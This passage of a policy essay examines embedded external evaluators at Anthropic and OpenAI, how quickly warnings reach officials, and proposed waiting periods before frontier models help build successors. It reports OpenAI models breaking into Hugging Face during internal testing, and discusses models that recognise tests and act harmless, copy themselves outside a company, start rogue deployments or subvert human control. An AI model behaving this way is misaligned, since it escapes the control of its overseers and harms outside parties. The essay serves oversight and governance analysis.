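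9 months between assessments + 2 months to publish = 11 months old

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during this gap.

METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes its models as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that section on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

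A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk had been low on 15 July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by then. If overseers had read the review the day it came out and taken six weeks to act, their measure would have taken effect 22 weeks after 15 July.

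Delay can make a reviewer's job easier. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. The review found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because the model had since been released and neither METR's own tests nor public reports suggested that it could automate research in any important field. Overseers deciding whether to allow a model's first use would have no such evidence.

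METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was much more current, describing October and appearing on 5 November. METR also read a private version of the August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to doubling its pace of research.

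| METR publication | What it describes | Published | Age on publication | Normal progress in that time, at today's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | 9 to 13 weeks | 4 to 6 months |
| Review on misalignment | 15 July | 20 October | 14 weeks | 6 months |
| Review on automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks | 7 months |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic | October | 5 November | 1 to 5 weeks | About 2 months at most |

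### Apollo Research's case for moving in

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model might do its worst damage while only its developer is using it, for example by starting a rogue deployment or corrupting the training of its successor. The Hugging Face incident also happened well before the final version of a model existed.

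The danger depends on the company as well as the model. Testers who receive only a model cannot tell whether the developer's monitoring covers every use of the model, or what staff do when they see something worrying. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses problems in Anthropic's August report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. No test of the finished model would have revealed this, but someone with access to the company's systems might have noticed it at the time.

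Apollo's other concern is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a deceptive model could therefore look harmless in tests and behave differently in ordinary work. This is a weaker argument for embedding, because a model that recognises tests might also recognise those run inside the company. But an embedded evaluator could compare earlier versions of the model and read records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to act harmless.

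Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees at every stage of development. It also insists on "meta-transparency", the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo argues that developers would benefit too, because an outsider can examine a secret training method and publish only a conclusion about it. Specialists could also share what they learn across developers, if more than one let them in. Apollo had an interest in making this case because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face incident supports its main point.

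### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

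EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-member METR team company equipment and a workspace. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Since the access is ongoing, they can investigate on an ordinary working day instead of waiting for the next risk report. That could cut the time between their looks to about a day, at least for the systems they have time to examine.

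METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them (also reported in Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. These terms are better than those for the October review of misalignment risk, which Anthropic had the right to block entirely. Anthropic asked for no redactions to that review, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

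A developer's right to redact matters more when evaluators see more. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from the assessment of research speed, but METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard even to describe without revealing secret information.

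Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor has its own subject, and OpenAI tailors access to it. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

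*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves which Transluce staff may take part. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

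Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning.

The other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, differ more from each other. According to terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample intermediate versions of the model. Goodfire, which studies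 the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

| Evaluator | What it can see | When | Who receives its findings | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's own risk team does | Ongoing | Anthropic and the public | Redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | OpenAI, then the public in two reports | Redactions; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
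| METR at OpenAI | One large training run and its monitoring records | First phase covers that run | OpenAI and the public | Redactions and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | A board committee in full; the public in part | Redactions; nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | As the collaboration progresses | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Redactions and possible delay |

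None of these arrangements gives evaluators permanent access. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest because it has no announced end. A six-week pilot covers about 12% of a year, and its evaluators would not see misbehavior that begins in week seven.

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But a pledge to "partner" is easy to keep, because either a six-week study of selected tests or an open-ended post inside the company would satisfy it. Of the two, only the open-ended post could give an overseer current information at any time of year.

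### Where an urgent finding can go

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model is copying itself to computers outside the company. The evaluator can tell the company's staff, who will probably want to stop it. Being able to report to someone outside the company matters when managers disagree about the danger, or when they intend to use an obedient model to seize power.

Anthropic and METR describe a route to the public. METR's freshest assessment was up to five weeks old when it appeared, and officials would still have to read it and respond. If they were as quick as the US government was in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within about a day and a half, the whole process could take:

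35 days to publish + 1½ days to react = 36½ days

Telephoning the same officials would cut this to about two days. METR might publish an urgent warning much faster than a long assessment, but it would still need to settle any redactions first.

OpenAI's arrangement has a more direct route, although it stays within the organisation. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, since Transluce may not publish anything about those. But the terms set no deadline for the committee to respond, and no government official receives the findings automatically.

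From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act may give evaluators' warnings another route to officials. A clear written warning from an evaluator would probably start the law's 72-hour reporting period, even if managers preferred not to investigate. But if a model had not yet hurt anybody, the law would apply only if the model had dangerously deceived its developer. The reporting provisions also give the officials who would receive the report no power to halt the model.

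The president of the evaluator METR gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September, and the chief executive of Apollo, another evaluator, has also spoken there. Such testimony can inform a future law, but a Senate hearing is too slow for reporting an emergency, such as a model that is escaping.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

A month before METR's team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job because it was not independent enough, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

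The first objection is based on METR's disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

METR can reply that *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out payment for this work, though companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, such as its criticism of the February risk report. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses.

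METR's first Frontier Risk Report, however, gives some support to Gyges. METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR says its work relies on good relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and none of these compromises seems serious, but an overseer that needs to be invited back has a reason to make more of them.

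The staffing objection depends on the team's job. Six people working 40 hours a week provide 240 hours. Keeping one person on duty at all times would take 168 of those, leaving 72 hours a week for everything else, including long investigations. Six is a reasonable number for writing a careful assessment every few months, but too few to also watch a large developer around the clock.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It cannot order Anthropic to stop a model, and Anthropic can end the voluntary arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Even legal powers do not guarantee timely action, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late. Gyges also suggests that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence does not require that reading. Companies usually prefer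 voluntary arrangements, and the public has already learned new things from this one.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant checks a company's figures against agreed rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and better terms for evaluators would not solve that problem. Good scores on a company's alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence made public, where other researchers can dispute it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said of the METR arrangement that access is useful only if evaluators have expertise and tests that others can repeat.

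### OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of credible partners, especially since nobody forced it to choose any, but concludes that the scheme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement cites the White House Accord but not the September promise, which looks to him like a retreat from that promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence, but its findings still mainly serve OpenAI.

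In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That might well deter an employee who wants to report a manager. By contrast, workers at an American nuclear plant can take a safety concern straight to a resident inspector.

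OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can request an official statement about something they learned informally. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement that Apollo wants to publish, Apollo may say so. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

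That reply is reasonable for a pilot meant to answer specific questions. METR may learn more from studying one training run closely than from a week of unrestricted access. But narrow access is a bad way to find unexpected problems. An evaluator assigned to one run will not see problems in another, and may never learn where to look without casual conversations or internal messages. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the September pledge still stands.

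### What a cleared government body would need

A government body could have the access that METR has at Anthropic, but by a legal right the company could not withdraw. Its staff would hold security clearances, so a developer could no longer keep evidence from them by calling it commercially sensitive. The government would choose and vet these staff, whereas OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. To act within hours, the body would also need staff on site at all times, live records, a duty officer and a named decision-maker.

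The on-site staff would have to work shifts, because AI agents work at night. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week ÷ 40), or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping two people on duty at each of five developers would take about 50. That is a third of the roughly 150 resident inspectors America's nuclear regulator had in 2022, so a government could afford it, but few people have the right skills. Many of them have worked at AI companies or have friends who do. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would therefore make recruitment harder, and a ban on recent employees would exclude some of the best candidates.

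Live records should show which models the developer is running, what each has permission to do, and which serious alerts its staff have been unable to dismiss. The developer should not be able to alter the overseers' copy. METR recommends investigating a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. These records could help with all three. On-site evaluators would still need to be able to talk to any employee in private.

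The duty officer, like the one in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, would have no contact with the model but could temporarily halt both training runs and models in use. The officer would take calls from the on-site staff at any hour and should work away from the company's managers, who might otherwise try to stop the officer from ordering a halt. The law would have to cover internal use by all staff, which the export order of June 2026 did not.

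An invented night shows how the parts would work together.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The live records show a serious alert that the developer's staff could not dismiss |
| 2:15 a.m. | On-site overseers begin questioning the staff on duty |
| 3:00 a.m. | They call the duty officer |
| 3:30 a.m. | The duty officer orders a temporary halt |
| 4:00 a.m. | The developer has stopped the model |
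| 3:30 a.m. the next day | Deadline for the named decision-maker to confirm, narrow or lift the halt |

The reaction time is two hours, and the slower work of interpreting the alert happens while the model is off. If a developer had one false alarm a month, and each kept the model off for a full day, the developer would lose 12 days a year, or about 3% of its time with the model. Developers would still object, particularly if other important work depended on the model. They should be able to appeal while the halt stays in force.

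One official, with a deputy, should make the decision. Everyone involved should know the official's name beforehand, so that a warning does not depend on a chance remark, as the one about Fable 5 did. A committee could set the rules, review each halt within days and decide on longer halts, but the first decision should not wait for a quorum.

A single official could also make bad decisions in secret, or fail to decide at all. The congressional intelligence committees should therefore learn of every serious alert at the same time as the official, whether or not it leads to a halt. This would be especially important if the government ran the AI project itself, because the official would be overseeing colleagues and perhaps a president's favourite programme.

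Clearance would not resolve Cotra's objection, because fewer scientists could check a secret body's reasoning than can check METR's. The body could publish its methods, the number of halts and its main conclusions, and say which conclusions depended on classified evidence. Independent evaluators with their own right to publish should also stay inside the companies, so that they could tell the public if the government's overseers stopped monitoring the developers.

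## Waiting periods that slow development to the speed of review

An overseer who must act within hours needs staff on every shift, live records and an official who can order a halt at night. A waiting period lengthens the time between a warning and the harm, so slower overseers may be able to act in time.

### Sixty days by law, fourteen by choice

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei describes a spectrum of such use in a passage that Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) quotes in full. At one end are routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, for which developers have used models for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that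 successor the next, without anyone taking part or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks that this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

During a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

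Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Two weeks is much longer than the 24-hour review Anthropic ran before its staff started using Mythos Preview. But that review delayed all internal use, while the new commitment lets staff use a model for other work from the first day.

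Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January.

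### Fingerprints filed with an auditor

A law would have to settle when the waiting period starts and which version of a model it applies to. Earlier in November, Anna Wang had suggested rules for both in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). Her rules apply to checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. The developer files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days after filing, the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing.

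Wang would start with a waiting period of 10 days and possibly raise it to 90. More capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that emerge only when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task.

Changing even one of a model's weights changes its fingerprint, so an auditor can confirm that the model in use is the one the developer filed, without keeping a copy that somebody could steal. Each later checkpoint also has a new fingerprint, and therefore its own waiting period. A developer that filed a checkpoint every week could give its staff a newer version every week after the first ten days, but each version would have been available for testing for at least ten days.

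Wang's rule blocks more than Amodei's because it covers all internal use except safety testing. It still lets the developer continue training the same model. Wang decided against blocking this training because doing so would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers could also collect better training methods during the wait and apply them all at once when it ended.

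In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, but only to deal with a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be doing damage when the developer has just trained a corrected one that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would then have a fixed number of days to confirm or revoke the exception.

Filed fingerprints don't reveal whether a developer is also running a model it never filed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nobody can verify a delay in internal use without an audited account of the company's computing, because a company that cheated would use computers nobody was monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a scheme in which the company logs every job, including who ran it and which finished model it used,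 if any. An auditor, or an evaluator inside the company, could then search the logs for research jobs that used a model still under review. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, which would be too slow to enforce a 14-day wait while it was running but could expose a breach afterwards.

### Two months of waiting, four months of delay

Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland, who works there, published the group's own results for two earlier milestones.

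| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are fairly small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple formula gives the effect of one wait, provided that the next model isn't ready before the wait ends:

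delay = waiting period × (1 − research pace with the old model ÷ research pace with the new one)

If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait delays the developer by 60 × (1 − 1/1.2), or 10 days. If it would double the pace, the delay is 30 days. The delay would be the full 60 days only if all research stopped. Delays from several models in a row add up, so the total can exceed the length of a single wait.

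The two sets of results are not independent, because they come from the same group's modelling. Lifland also describes the assumptions as generous. The wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The figures for the two milestones are medians of wide distributions. According to ronbodkin, the group's median forecast for automating white-collar work is July 2027, so the longer wait would move it to the last few months of that year. The variant model by ronbodkin moves the same milestone by about 20 months, so the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive is much larger than the effect of the proposed wait.

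In the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continued during the delay. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Restricting computing power could slow development more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Such a cap slows research whichever model does it, so a slightly older model cannot make up the difference. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively rate caps and waiting periods as about equally good, with caps perhaps slightly ahead. Political difficulties aside, they would combine the two policies, because a cap slows development immediately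 while the benefits of a waiting period come later.

### Review time for each model

Total delay measures how much later a dangerous capability arrives. Overseers also need to know how long they have to review each model before it starts building the next one. A 60-day waiting period gives them 60 days however fast AI is progressing, instead of leaving the length of the review to the developer.

If the developer has to file each model with its overseers, they learn of it on the first day. For dangers that come from using the model to build a successor, the timing condition for committees then becomes much simpler:

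reaction time < waiting period

A committee that takes six weeks, as Congress did over Nicaragua, fails this test with a 14-day wait and passes with 60 or 90 days. But it would also need evidence to consider. Suppose the developer takes 14 days to submit an updated safety argument, the deadline IAPS proposed, and outside testing takes six weeks, as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI did.

| Waiting period | What the overseers could finish | Days to spare |
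|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Receive the developer's argument, with no time for a committee to consider it | 0 |
| 60 days | Receive the argument, then deliberate for six weeks | 4 |
| 90 days | Test the model for six weeks, then deliberate for six weeks | 6 |

A 14-day wait would suit a single official with staff already inside the company, because work could begin on the first day. A 60-day wait is just long enough for a quick committee that trusts the developer's evidence, and 90 days would let the committee gather some of its own. Even 90 days would have been too short for METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report, which appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the date they described.

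Under a plain waiting period, the developer may go ahead when the wait ends even if the overseers haven't finished, so any delay on their part favours the developer. American agencies often miss deadlines that Congress sets. Amodei's version is better because the agency could extend the wait. He also wants the government to be able to block internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Under the approval rule that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, a slow board would hold up the developer rather than let a model through.

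A waiting period does not prevent harm that a model causes during the wait. Both Amodei's and Wang's rules allow internal testing, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. Someone could also steal a model on its second day. Overseers would still need alerts and the power to halt a model in such cases, but they would not have to decide overnight whether the model should help build its successor.

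### When the next model arrives before the wait ends

Developers may finish new models faster than overseers can clear them. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton reproduces a METR chart in which a series of new Anthropic models became available to most of the company's staff between late February and late September 2026.

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 30 days but must wait 60 days before using each one for research. Model A is ready on day 0, B on day 30 and C on day 60. On day 60 the developer may start using A, while B is halfway through its wait and C is just beginning. From then on, two models are always under review, and the model used for research is two generations behind the newest.

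Each model still gets its 60 days, but the committee now has to reach a decision every 30. If one decision takes six weeks of the committee's full attention, it can finish eight or nine a year while twelve models arrive. A longer wait would not help. The average number of models under review equals the waiting period divided by the time between models, so a longer wait would add to the queue without slowing new arrivals very much.

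| A new model every | Under review with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait | Full attention available for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 90 days |
| 30 days | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 30 days |
| 7 days | 2 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 7 days |

The committee could appoint several teams and have each review one model from start to finish. It could also limit how many models a developer may have under review. If the developer in the example could submit only every second model, the committee would have 60 days to review each, and research would slow down a little further. If a developer produced a new model every week, the committee would have to set some limit of this kind, unless reviewers examined only what had changed since the last version and relied on their earlier work for the rest.

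At today's trend, a developer makes about four months' worth of normal progress in 60 days. If ten years of progress happened in one year, it would make 20 months' worth in the same time. Overseers would still have only 60 days to examine a model that differed far more from anything they had seen, which is a good reason to let an agency lengthen the wait.

### Ninety days in public

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would also bar a model from helping to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Customers, researchers and reporters could then help find its problems, as they normally do with a product. They can work quickly, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

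Some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that cannot trust a model with the public should not trust it to design the next one either. This argument is persuasive for models that might deceive their developers but less so for misuse, because a model that would help a terrorist make a weapon might be fairly safe among a few vetted researchers.

Patel would let companies release a version with extra safeguards, which might refuse to do AI research, and keep the unrestricted version for their staff. The public would then test a somewhat different system from the one building the successor, and the safeguards might hide some of the unrestricted version's faults. Even so, this arrangement would be better than delaying only the public release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, warns against that policy unless development and internal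 use also slow down.

### Whether a few months are worth having

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14 days so inadequate as to be nearly beyond words. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models will pass before humans lose control, and that no progress at all happens during each wait:

6 × 14 = 84 days

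Even on these favourable assumptions, the policy gains less than three months. Häggström also objects to Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait alone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do.

The AI Futures Project also wants more time, because it thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. It would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international agreement. An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), suggested that companies should use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months before. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But in September he hoped for "an extra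 year or two", and Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

A few months would not solve alignment, as the critics say, and the case for a 60-day wait rests more on review. If a committee found in that time that a model was deceiving its developer, it could keep the model out of its successor's training for as long as necessary. That benefit depends on the quality of the review, and if nobody examines the model, the wait provides only a delay. Fourteen days is too short for most bodies to conduct a useful review or delay development by much, although Lifland sees some value in practising.

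### Falling behind rivals

Early use of a new model is valuable to its developer. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as saying that access to the company's Astra model before its public release had raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. Amodei's wait would leave much product work unaffected, but a company that delayed its research for 60 days while its competitors did not could lose much of its lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that held all of them to the same wait would largely remove this problem within the United States.

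A waiting period would not bind China, and the American lead in research is only a few months, so a delay of three and a half to five months could use up all of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that computing power is the more important advantage, and there the United States leads by about nine to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Parrack also thinks that a lead is little use if China can steal it overnight, and that slower development would give companies time to improve their security.

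Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models' outputs and could steal any better methods that American companies developed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. These replies make a wait of two or three months look acceptable, but they would be weaker for a wait of nine months, or if Chinese companies obtained many more advanced chips.

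### Small steps under the threshold

A waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities" gives developers an incentive to improve in small steps. Suppose it applies to any model at least 10% better than its predecessor, on some agreed measure. A developer could release ten models to its staff, each 9% better than the last, without ever having to wait, and the tenth would be about 2.4 times (1.09^10) as capable as the model it started with.

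Wang avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait. A model with a 9% improvement would still avoid the wait. After a second 9% improvement, the next model would be about 19% better (1.09^2 ≈ 1.19) than the last one to have waited, so the rule would cover it. Developers who wrongly claimed that a model fell below the threshold would face a penalty. The rule would apply only above a minimum level of capability, to exempt harmless models.

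Some improvements would still avoid the waiting period because they leave the weights unchanged. A developer could give an approved model better tools, run more copies of it or improve how the copies work together. The whole system would become more capable, but the model's fingerprint would stay the same. Overseers would have to treat a large change of this kind as a new model, and somebody would have to judge what counts as large.

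### Who sets the pace

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had objected in similar terms to Amodei's first call for slower development. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished, and said that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline them. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

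The suspicion extends beyond opponents of regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the chief executive of the leading company to decide how fast everyone develops it.

Amodei's plan contains some protection against this. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with the new rules to shield companies from lawsuits. He also says that liability is not enough. A court can award damages only after something has gone wrong and somebody has found out, so liability is a poor defence against an irreversible mistake inside a company.

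A waiting period also leaves less room for favouritism than most rules, since anyone who knows the filing date can work out when the 60 days end. The remaining discretion is over which models have to wait and when to extend the period. A company that helped write the threshold could set it just above its own next model. Officials could use extensions to punish a company they disliked, which is a real risk after the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The law could apply one threshold to every developer and require the agency to give the congressional intelligence committees its reasons for each extension.
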